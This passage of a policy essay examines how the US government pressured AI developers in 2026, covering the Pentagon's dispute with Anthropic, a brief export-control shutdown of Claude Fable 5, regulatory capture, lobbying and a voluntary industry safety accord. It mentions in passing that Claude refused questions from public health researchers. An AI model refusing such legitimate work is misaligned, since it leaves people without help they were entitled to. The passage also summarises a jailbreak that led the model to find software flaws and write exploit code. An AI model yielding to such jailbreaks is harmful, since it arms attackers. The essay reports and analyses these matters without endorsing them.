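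The record gives this argument some support. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered to grant exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called them for permission when the need arose. A commander could hardly accept having to call a company during an operation. Anthropic might also have added to its two limits. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of essential technology keeps control over lawful military uses.

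The obvious reply to Thompson's objection is that Anthropic was declining business, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This reply is strong only because other suppliers existed. If Anthropic had been the only company able to provide what the military needed, its refusal would have settled national policy, and the objection would be much harder to answer. A developer's refusal therefore has the most effect when the developer is so far ahead that its power is itself alarming, which is also when a government has most reason to compel it or take it over.

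Another view is that both sides were arguing over a decision that belonged to Congress. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed his own brief for Anthropic, has argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI. No federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. The Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes restrict wiretaps and searches, but agencies can still buy many kinds of personal data from commercial brokers. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

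This view best explains why the phrase "all lawful uses" caused so much trouble, since the law ruled out so little. A statute would have bound OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and elected legislators would have written it, which meets Thompson's objection. But Congress has left these gaps open for years, and a president who wants wide latitude can veto a bill that closes them. Statutes can also fail in secret, as happened with the NSA's phone records programme. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit, which makes it valuable but not enough.

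### How far can citizens rely on a refusal?

Anthropic's refusal turned a private negotiation into a public argument about surveillance and weapons, and the criticism that followed led OpenAI to tighten its own contract. One company's refusal works fairly well as a warning to the public, but it is a weak barrier to a determined government, which needs only one supplier to agree.

Suppose five developers have models good enough for a particular government use, and each is 80 per cent likely to refuse it. If they decide independently, the government would find at least one willing supplier about two times in three. Even if each were 90 per cent likely to refuse, it would find one about four times in ten. These numbers are only illustrative, and real companies do not decide independently. When the government punishes one developer, the others become less likely to refuse. Trade associations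 told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

Competition works against this kind of protection. Open-weight models weaken it further, since a government can run one on its own computers without anyone's permission. Rival developers could refuse jointly, and some of their employees would probably support that. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but OpenAI had already taken the contract.

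A contract also protects the public poorly. If the Pentagon had signed on Anthropic's terms and then broken them, Anthropic would probably not have known, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic's inability to interfere helped persuade Lin that the company was harmless, but it would also have made the company's limits hard to enforce. The people under surveillance would not have been parties to the contract and could not have sued to enforce it.

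A developer could instead train its model to refuse certain tasks, which would be closer to the old protection Buterin describes, in which soldiers and officials sometimes refused orders. But the D.C. Circuit's majority counted the influence of Claude's training as part of the risk. On that reading, the better a built-in refusal works, the stronger the government's grounds for excluding the company that built it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Built-in refusals can also hinder research, as the public health researchers found when Claude would not answer them.

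Citizens also cannot know which of a company's principles will last. On 24 February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, citing its competitors. Hegseth delivered his ultimatum the same day, though there is no evidence that the two events were connected. Within a week, the company had kept another commitment despite a threat from the president.

Anthropic could afford to keep that one. On 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised in a public offering, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer that depended on federal contracts might not have survived the 27 days before the first injunction, so it would have had good reason to sign.

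## Does the state stay out if it builds no oversight body?

Anthropic won its first injunction against the government on 26 March 2026. Eleven weeks later, a different department, relying on a different law, caused it to switch off its two newest models worldwide. The United States had no AI regulator, and ten days before the shutdown its president had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Both sides of the dispute need to assume that a state without oversight machinery has little power over developers, and the events of June are therefore a good test of that assumption.

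### The order that ruled out licensing

President Trump signed the executive order in private on 2 June. He had called off the signing of an earlier version on 21 May. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, he worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, reportedly raised concerns shortly before Trump backed out, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

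Accounts of that earlier version conflict. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reported that it would have made a 90-day review of new models mandatory. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference between the versions, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Pompilio's (2026) *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, on the legal site Lawfare, called the signed order nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published in May. The last two accounts compare the texts, so the earlier draft was probably voluntary too. The White House seems to have argued about how long officials could study a model, and hardly at all about whether developers had to submit one.

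Under the signed order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA run the process and consult the Commerce Department through NIST. CAISI has no leading role. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that classified thresholds would let officials widen the review without telling the public.

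The executive order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This limit applies only to that section, and the order, like most executive orders, leaves intact every power that the law already grants to a department.

Even the voluntary part puts some pressure on developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a memorandum for the law firm Skadden, that developers who stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts. WilmerHale expects in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the voluntary terms may well become procurement standards over time.

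### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave some Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The administration had already tried to stop the release, according to an Axios report cited in the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

Late in the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that Anthropic had roughly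 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not determine users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. BIS uses these letters to tell an individual company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to sign off on the letter (S&P Global, 2026).

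Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets the bureau require a licence where an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is a poor fit for Lutnick's letter, which covered Canadians as well as Russians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on such grounds.

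It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software did not count if the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights.

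The department's likely argument is that access lets a foreign company copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay replies that skilled people can also reverse engineer ordinary software, but the rules do not treat giving a foreign national a compiled program as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He considers the legal authority plausible because an answer that helps someone attack a computer might itself be controlled technology, but he doubts that this authority justifies a ban on all foreign use.

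### What the government knew

Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the company said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found the jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

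The government took this much more seriously than Anthropic did. Sacks, by then out of office, said that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model but the company had refused. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Anthropic did not mention an earlier request in its 12 June statement or its longer 30 June account, so it is hard to know who is right about that.

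There is better evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when given the same tasks. Every model the company tested could produce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, foreign spies could already get from a Chinese company anything the order kept from them. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and the government has not published a test that contradicts Anthropic's findings.

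CAISI's part in the decision remains unclear. When a member of the House committee asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also said that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, though he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so in early June, it is hard to see how its work could have supported the letter. Only CAISI's report could settle the matter, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month.

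### How the order ended

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked which tests supported the decision, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They wanted answers by 26 June. That day Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

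In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

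Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order while it was in force. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies, which leaves mainly claims that officials exceeded their statute or violated the Constitution. The bureau's rules let a company ask the under secretary to reconsider an action, but that would have meant asking Kessler to overrule his superior. Legion, a small legal software company and Anthropic customer with engineers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the statute. It called the harm to its business "existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion had dropped the case by 7 July, according to Sawicki (2026), *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, so no judge ruled on whether the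 order was legal.

The shutdown lasted 18 days, which is a long time in an industry where the lead changes every couple of months.

### Power without procedure

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline without an AI statute or a licensing office. Other general laws give officials similar leverage over developers, as the table shows.

| General power | What it is for | Use against AI developers |
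|---|---|---|
| Export control | Keeping sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries | Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Procurement | Choosing the government's suppliers | The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic |
| Defense Production Act | Directing industry to meet defence needs | President Biden's 2023 order that developers report large training runs, which Trump revoked; Hegseth's threat to Anthropic |

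None of these laws requires an official to test a model before acting against its developer. A state that refuses to build an oversight body therefore gives up very little power, but it lacks the knowledge such a body would provide and a procedure that would force officials to use it.

The June order suggests that the government lacked procedure more than expertise. It had people who could test Fable 5. Anthropic says that federal officials, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before the release. But nothing required Lutnick to consult those people first, or to record what they had told him. A rule that officials must compare a suspect model with those already on sale would have raised the most important question before the shutdown, rather than six days after it, when four members of Congress asked. Extra money for CAISI would not have helped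 if the secretary could still ignore its advice.

An agency can act quickly and still give reasons. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the plane's second fatal crash, and published an order explaining the evidence. So even if the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks claimed, and a month of hearings would have given attackers a month to use it, Lutnick could have explained his decision. Anthropic's complaint was similar. It has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

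The executive order of 2 June was meant to provide a process, but officials had until 1 August to design it. When Lutnick sent his letter, nobody had agreed which models it would cover or how developers would take part. The process was also voluntary, but when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the order.

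OpenAI had apparently understood this already. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it would first release the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Because this was a request, there was no order to appeal.

### The libertarian reply

A libertarian can accept nearly all of this and still oppose an oversight body. If officials abused a vague export law, Congress should make the law less vague. Adding a special power over AI would leave the vague law in place for the next secretary.

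This remedy has worked before. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which stopped presidents from using the act to control books, films and other "informational materials". When the Trump administration tried to ban the video app TikTok under the act in 2020, federal judges blocked the ban, relying largely on that amendment. The government prevailed only after Congress passed a law specifically about TikTok in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld. Narrowing the general power had moved the decision from one official to the legislature. Congress could protect AI models in the same way, for example by stating that a customer's use of a model is not an export.

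Libertarians also argue that a standing regulator would make scandalous interventions routine. The June order embarrassed the government, provoked a lawsuit, a bipartisan letter and a protest from security executives, and was gone within three weeks. If a permanent office refused or delayed models every month, each refusal would attract much less attention. BIS handles tens of thousands of export licence applications a year, and few people outside the affected companies hear about any of them. The FAA example also supports this side, because the agency kept the 737 MAX grounded for twenty months, until November 2020. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, in Andrew Ng's newsletter, adds the danger of capture, in which only a few companies' models get through review.

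These are good arguments, but the claim about routine is less certain than it looks. Staged release at the government's request is already becoming normal without a regulator. When the controls ended, Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is the language of licensing. Permanent agencies also don't always grow more active. As of July, BIS had not added any company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cites. How often an agency acts depends heavily on what its political superiors want.

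The remedy of narrower powers also has a practical problem, because Washington is expanding those powers. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. On 15 November, with the bill still not law, the bureau issued a rule restricting foreign companies' remote use of advanced AI chips. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has statutory authority for all of it. The rule concerns chips rather than models, and the bureau will take public comments after publication, an opportunity Anthropic did not get. But the rule also gives BIS a new power to send "is informed" letters. A president who likes these powers can veto a bill that cuts them back, just as he can veto one that creates a regulator.

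Narrower powers would also leave nobody able to stop a release that really was dangerous. Some libertarians would accept that and rely on courts to punish the harm afterwards. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI start from the same uncertainty about future models but reach the opposite conclusion. In a Lawfare interview, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), they argue that governments should build institutional capacity aggressively now, because AI could transform society within a decade and nobody knows how dangerous it will be.

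### What would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would be the number of such orders since June. If BIS had sent many more letters about models, libertarians could hardly claim that having no regulator keeps intervention rare. If June remained the only case, they could fairly say that one mistake, corrected in 18 days, did less harm than a permanent licensing system would.

No reliable public count exists, because the bureau sends these letters confidentially. The public learned of the June letter because Anthropic announced it that evening, and a smaller company that feared the penalties might have kept quiet. The four members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had sent, or intended to send, similar letters to other developers. A low count would also be ambiguous, since developers who know about the bureau's "tools" may delay or change a model before anyone orders them to. A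 useful count would include requests like the one to OpenAI, which are even harder to detect.

Europe will provide a comparison, because the EU AI Office has been able to restrict and withdraw models since August 2026. If libertarians are right, the office will use that power more and more often, on weaker and weaker grounds. If supporters of oversight are right, it will withdraw few models, and each time it will publish reasons that the developer can contest in court. Several years of decisions would test both predictions, though a European office that oversees mostly American companies may be more cautious, or more hostile, than an American one would be.

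CAISI's test results on Fable 5 already exist, and their contents and dates would show whether Lutnick's letter followed the advice of the government's own experts, contradicted it or went out before they had finished. If the experts had advised him to send it, the argument that he acted in ignorance would fail, but the complaint about procedure would remain. From January 2027 the new committee chairs in Congress will be able to subpoena the results.

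## Would an oversight body check the companies or join them?

Even if Congress wrote CAISI into law, funded it properly and required future commerce secretaries to consult it, the companies might still end up steering it. Thierer cites regulatory capture as a reason to reject government control of AI, and many people who want strict rules worry about it too. Economists have studied the problem for more than fifty years, mostly in older industries such as oil, trucking and air travel.

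### Stigler's theory of capture

In the best-known account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. People now associate him with the phrase "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it.

Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can ask the state to use that power to pay it a subsidy, keep out new rivals, handicap substitutes or fix prices. He thought most industries would rather have protection from rivals than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it.

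He then had to explain why a democracy would agree. One of his examples was the quota on imported oil, which he said cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or about $25 a person. A refiner with millions at stake will pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions. A motorist who would save $25 has little reason to learn that the quota exists, and she cannot vote on it separately because she elects a representative who decides hundreds of other questions. A representative who turns down ten industries makes ten determined enemies and wins very few grateful voters. An essay in ProMarket (2021) traces part of this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. An industry also knows far more about its own costs and risks than the public does, and often more than its regulator.

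Some of Stigler's evidence is striking. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Other evidence is weak. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. Another ProMarket essay admires Stigler's paper but puts overclaiming first among the paper's faults.

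Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version of his theory, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. A rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. Big drug companies, for example, can more easily afford the trials required to prove that a new drug is safe and effective. The Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its costs led many small banks to close or sell. On this view, a good AI safety rule might also help the biggest developers.

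### What happened to the airlines

The Civil Aeronautics Board is the classic case of a regulator siding with the companies it oversaw. According to Stigler, the board had not allowed any new trunk airlines (major long-distance carriers) since Congress created it in 1938, and airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968. Between 1950 and 1974 it granted none of the 79 applications it received from companies that wanted to enter the industry.

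Airlines that flew only within California were outside the board's control and charged less. In 1974 a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, 338 miles, cost $18.75, while a flight from Chicago to Minneapolis, one mile longer, cost $38.89. The protected airlines spent much of the difference on extra flights with empty seats, because they could not compete on price.

Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the controls, and the board closed at the end of 1984. American airlines carried about 275 million passengers in 1978 and about 465 million in 1990. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the median fare had fallen by almost 40 per cent since 1980 after inflation. Deregulation was not the only cause, since better aircraft had been lowering fares for decades. It also did not keep the industry open permanently. Most of the new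 airlines failed, and four companies now carry about three-quarters of domestic traffic.

When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it left safety with a separate agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had been given that job twenty years earlier. Flying kept getting safer after the Civil Aeronautics Board closed. The airlines had found the board worth capturing because it decided who could sell tickets and at what price. Licensing AI models would combine safety regulation with control over who can compete, because an official who refuses a model on safety grounds also keeps a competitor out of the market. Companies would have much less to gain from capturing an office that only tests models and publishes the results.

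### The AI industry's money and people

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviewees worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that emphasised the wrong goals. If they were right, the lack of an oversight body could itself be a result of capture. Libertarians who cite capture usually worry instead about a strong agency that shelters large firms.

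The study measured expert opinion rather than influence. Lobbying spending is easier to measure than influence. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 to about $3 million over the same years. Meta, which lobbies on many issues besides AI, spent about $26 million in 2025.

Campaign money has grown much faster. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light federal rules, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. A rival network, Public First, received money from Anthropic and campaigned for stricter regulation.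 The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published soon after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

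Leading the Future's better record means little because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It helped defeat Bores in a Democratic primary in June, but it also spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina. By comparison, Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, and the cryptocurrency industry's main committee spent $166 million.

Disclosure is a problem on both sides, according to HR NEWS. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

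Stigler's theory fits this election only partly. An industry formed a well-funded group and punished a legislator who had regulated it. But a leading developer funded the other side, and the public was attentive, since two-thirds of voters told exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. The networks also disagree about who should regulate. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* describes a central dispute over whether one federal system should override state laws. Most developers would probably benefit more from a weak federal law that cancelled stricter state laws than from no federal law at all.

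People also move between the companies and the government. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. That year the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and the former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI.

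Stigler suspected that legislative leaders collected much of their reward outside politics, for instance through their law firms. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may go easy on it without anyone offering him anything. But hiring from industry also gives a government people who understand the models, and there is no public evidence that any of these moves changed a decision.

### Do developers want rules that shut out rivals?

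Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, told an audience at Georgetown University in September that companies asking for both regulations and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he did not name Anthropic, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked days earlier for permission to coordinate with rivals. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules.

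Critics question the timing of the requests to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a July Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Those models trail the best closed ones by only a few months and cost less to use. OpenAI has reportedly also backed a bill to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, called the requests "very suspicious timing", and von Thun warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel".

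Washington has at times behaved as these critics fear. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to settle how it would treat frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House then kept the resulting rulebook private and that smaller developers objected. Companies that cannot read the rules have trouble following them, which gives an advantage to the companies that attended the meeting.

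A sincere request for regulation can look exactly like a self-interested one. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two kinds of supporter, Baptists who disapproved of drinking and bootleggers who wanted no legal competition. A developer can have both kinds of motive at once, and Loke and von Thun each accept that the companies' worries about safety are real. It would also be odd for OpenAI's president to spend so heavily against candidates who support stricter rules if those rules were simply a good way to exclude rivals.

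Looking at whom a rule would burden is more useful than guessing at motives. Suppose that compliance costs every developer $10 million a year. That would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, and 20 per cent for one with revenue of $50 million. California's SB 53 largely avoids burdening small companies in this way by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Stigler himself found that politics sometimes favours small firms. Under the oil import quota, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

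Open-weight models are the harder case because the developer's size makes no difference. No publisher of open weights could obey a law requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. Someone who fears irreversible misuse would support that law, and so would a company that is losing customers to free models. Rules on internal deployment help distinguish these motives, because they mostly affect the leading developers and do little harm to open publishers. A developer that asks for strict rules on release but resists rules on its own unreleased models deserves to be suspected of protecting its business.

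### Permission to slow down together

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on pace, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes one such case. Antitrust experts told Reuters that existing doctrines already let companies cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver for safety talks.

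The companies may have asked for more than talks. By October they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Rivals can warn one another about a dangerous flaw without harming customers, but if they agree to release fewer or later models, they are acting like a cartel, whatever their reason. The Civil Aeronautics Board allowed a similar agreement in 1971, when it let American, TWA and United cut their flights on some transcontinental routes because they wanted fuller planes. The board's approval protected the airlines from antitrust suits, and passengers were left with fewer flights.

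A joint slowdown in AI might still make development safer, but the companies need an exemption only if they agree on the pace among themselves. If a public body set a limit and every developer obeyed it, there would be no private agreement to exempt. Part of the demand for an exemption therefore comes from the lack of a public body that could set a limit.

### The White House Accord

So far the government has mostly left the companies to set standards together. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

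- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but they did not ask Congress to do so right away.

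These promises are sensible, and the one about hacking was overdue after the Hugging Face attack. But the accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it neither sets up a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor. Enron also chose its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and in 2000 paid it more for consulting and other work than for checking its accounts.

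The administration has since added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met members of the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. Publishing the auditors' findings would give outsiders new information, but CNA's summary of the White House statement does not mention publication.

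The same meeting shows how officials and companies can start to take the same public position. Both groups reaffirmed the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, which protects bank transfers and private messages. That may well be right, but the companies that made the discoveries were helping to reassure the public about them. The officials on the Force also deal with the same companies in other roles. Ferguson is investigating two of the signatories, and Emil Michael buys AI for the Pentagon and led its fight with Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the signatories' joint meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

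### Would the state become a shareholder?

A government that owned part of a developer would gain from its success. Mint's *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry*, a Wall Street Journal story from June, reports that senior officials had discussed such stakes after Sam Altman pitched the idea to the administration in 2025. The US government had already taken nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without board seats, by converting $11.1 billion in subsidies into shares (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*).

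The officials disagreed about what the shares would be for. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put them into the new investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Most of the industry apart from OpenAI was unenthusiastic, and Anthropic was reportedly not in the talks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a July Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting each leading company contribute 5 per cent. No deal seems to have followed.

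Critics see a conflict of interest in government ownership of AI developers, and a rough calculation shows how large it could be. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, about what Semafor suggests for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a safety rule would cut its value by 1 per cent, or $10 billion, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose $500 million. That is fifty times CAISI's annual appropriation. With half the shares, the government would lose $5 billion.

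The government already has an interest in every company's profits, however, because it taxes them at 21 per cent. Owning shares in only a few developers would give officials a reason to protect those developers from newcomers and free models, much as the aviation board protected the trunk airlines. A broad tax, which Thierer accepts, would give the public a share of the profits without that incentive.

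In June Senator Sanders planned a bill to transfer half the equity of the top AI companies, much more than 5 per cent, to a public fund. The best argument for this is that it would make the companies' leaders indirectly answerable to voters. Voters cannot remove Mark Zuckerberg from Meta, but a fund with half the votes could probably remove almost any chief executive, and voters could remove the politicians who appoint the fund's managers.

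One set of managers would then hold half of every leading developer. Rivalry between the companies now limits their power, but it would come to depend on whether those managers let them compete. In February the president had to use a doubtful statute to punish Anthropic, and a judge stopped much of the punishment. A president who controlled the fund could have replaced Anthropic's directors instead, leaving a judge little to review. Sanders could reduce this danger by giving the fund nonvoting shares, but then it would no longer be a check on the companies.

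### Does a weak state invite capture?

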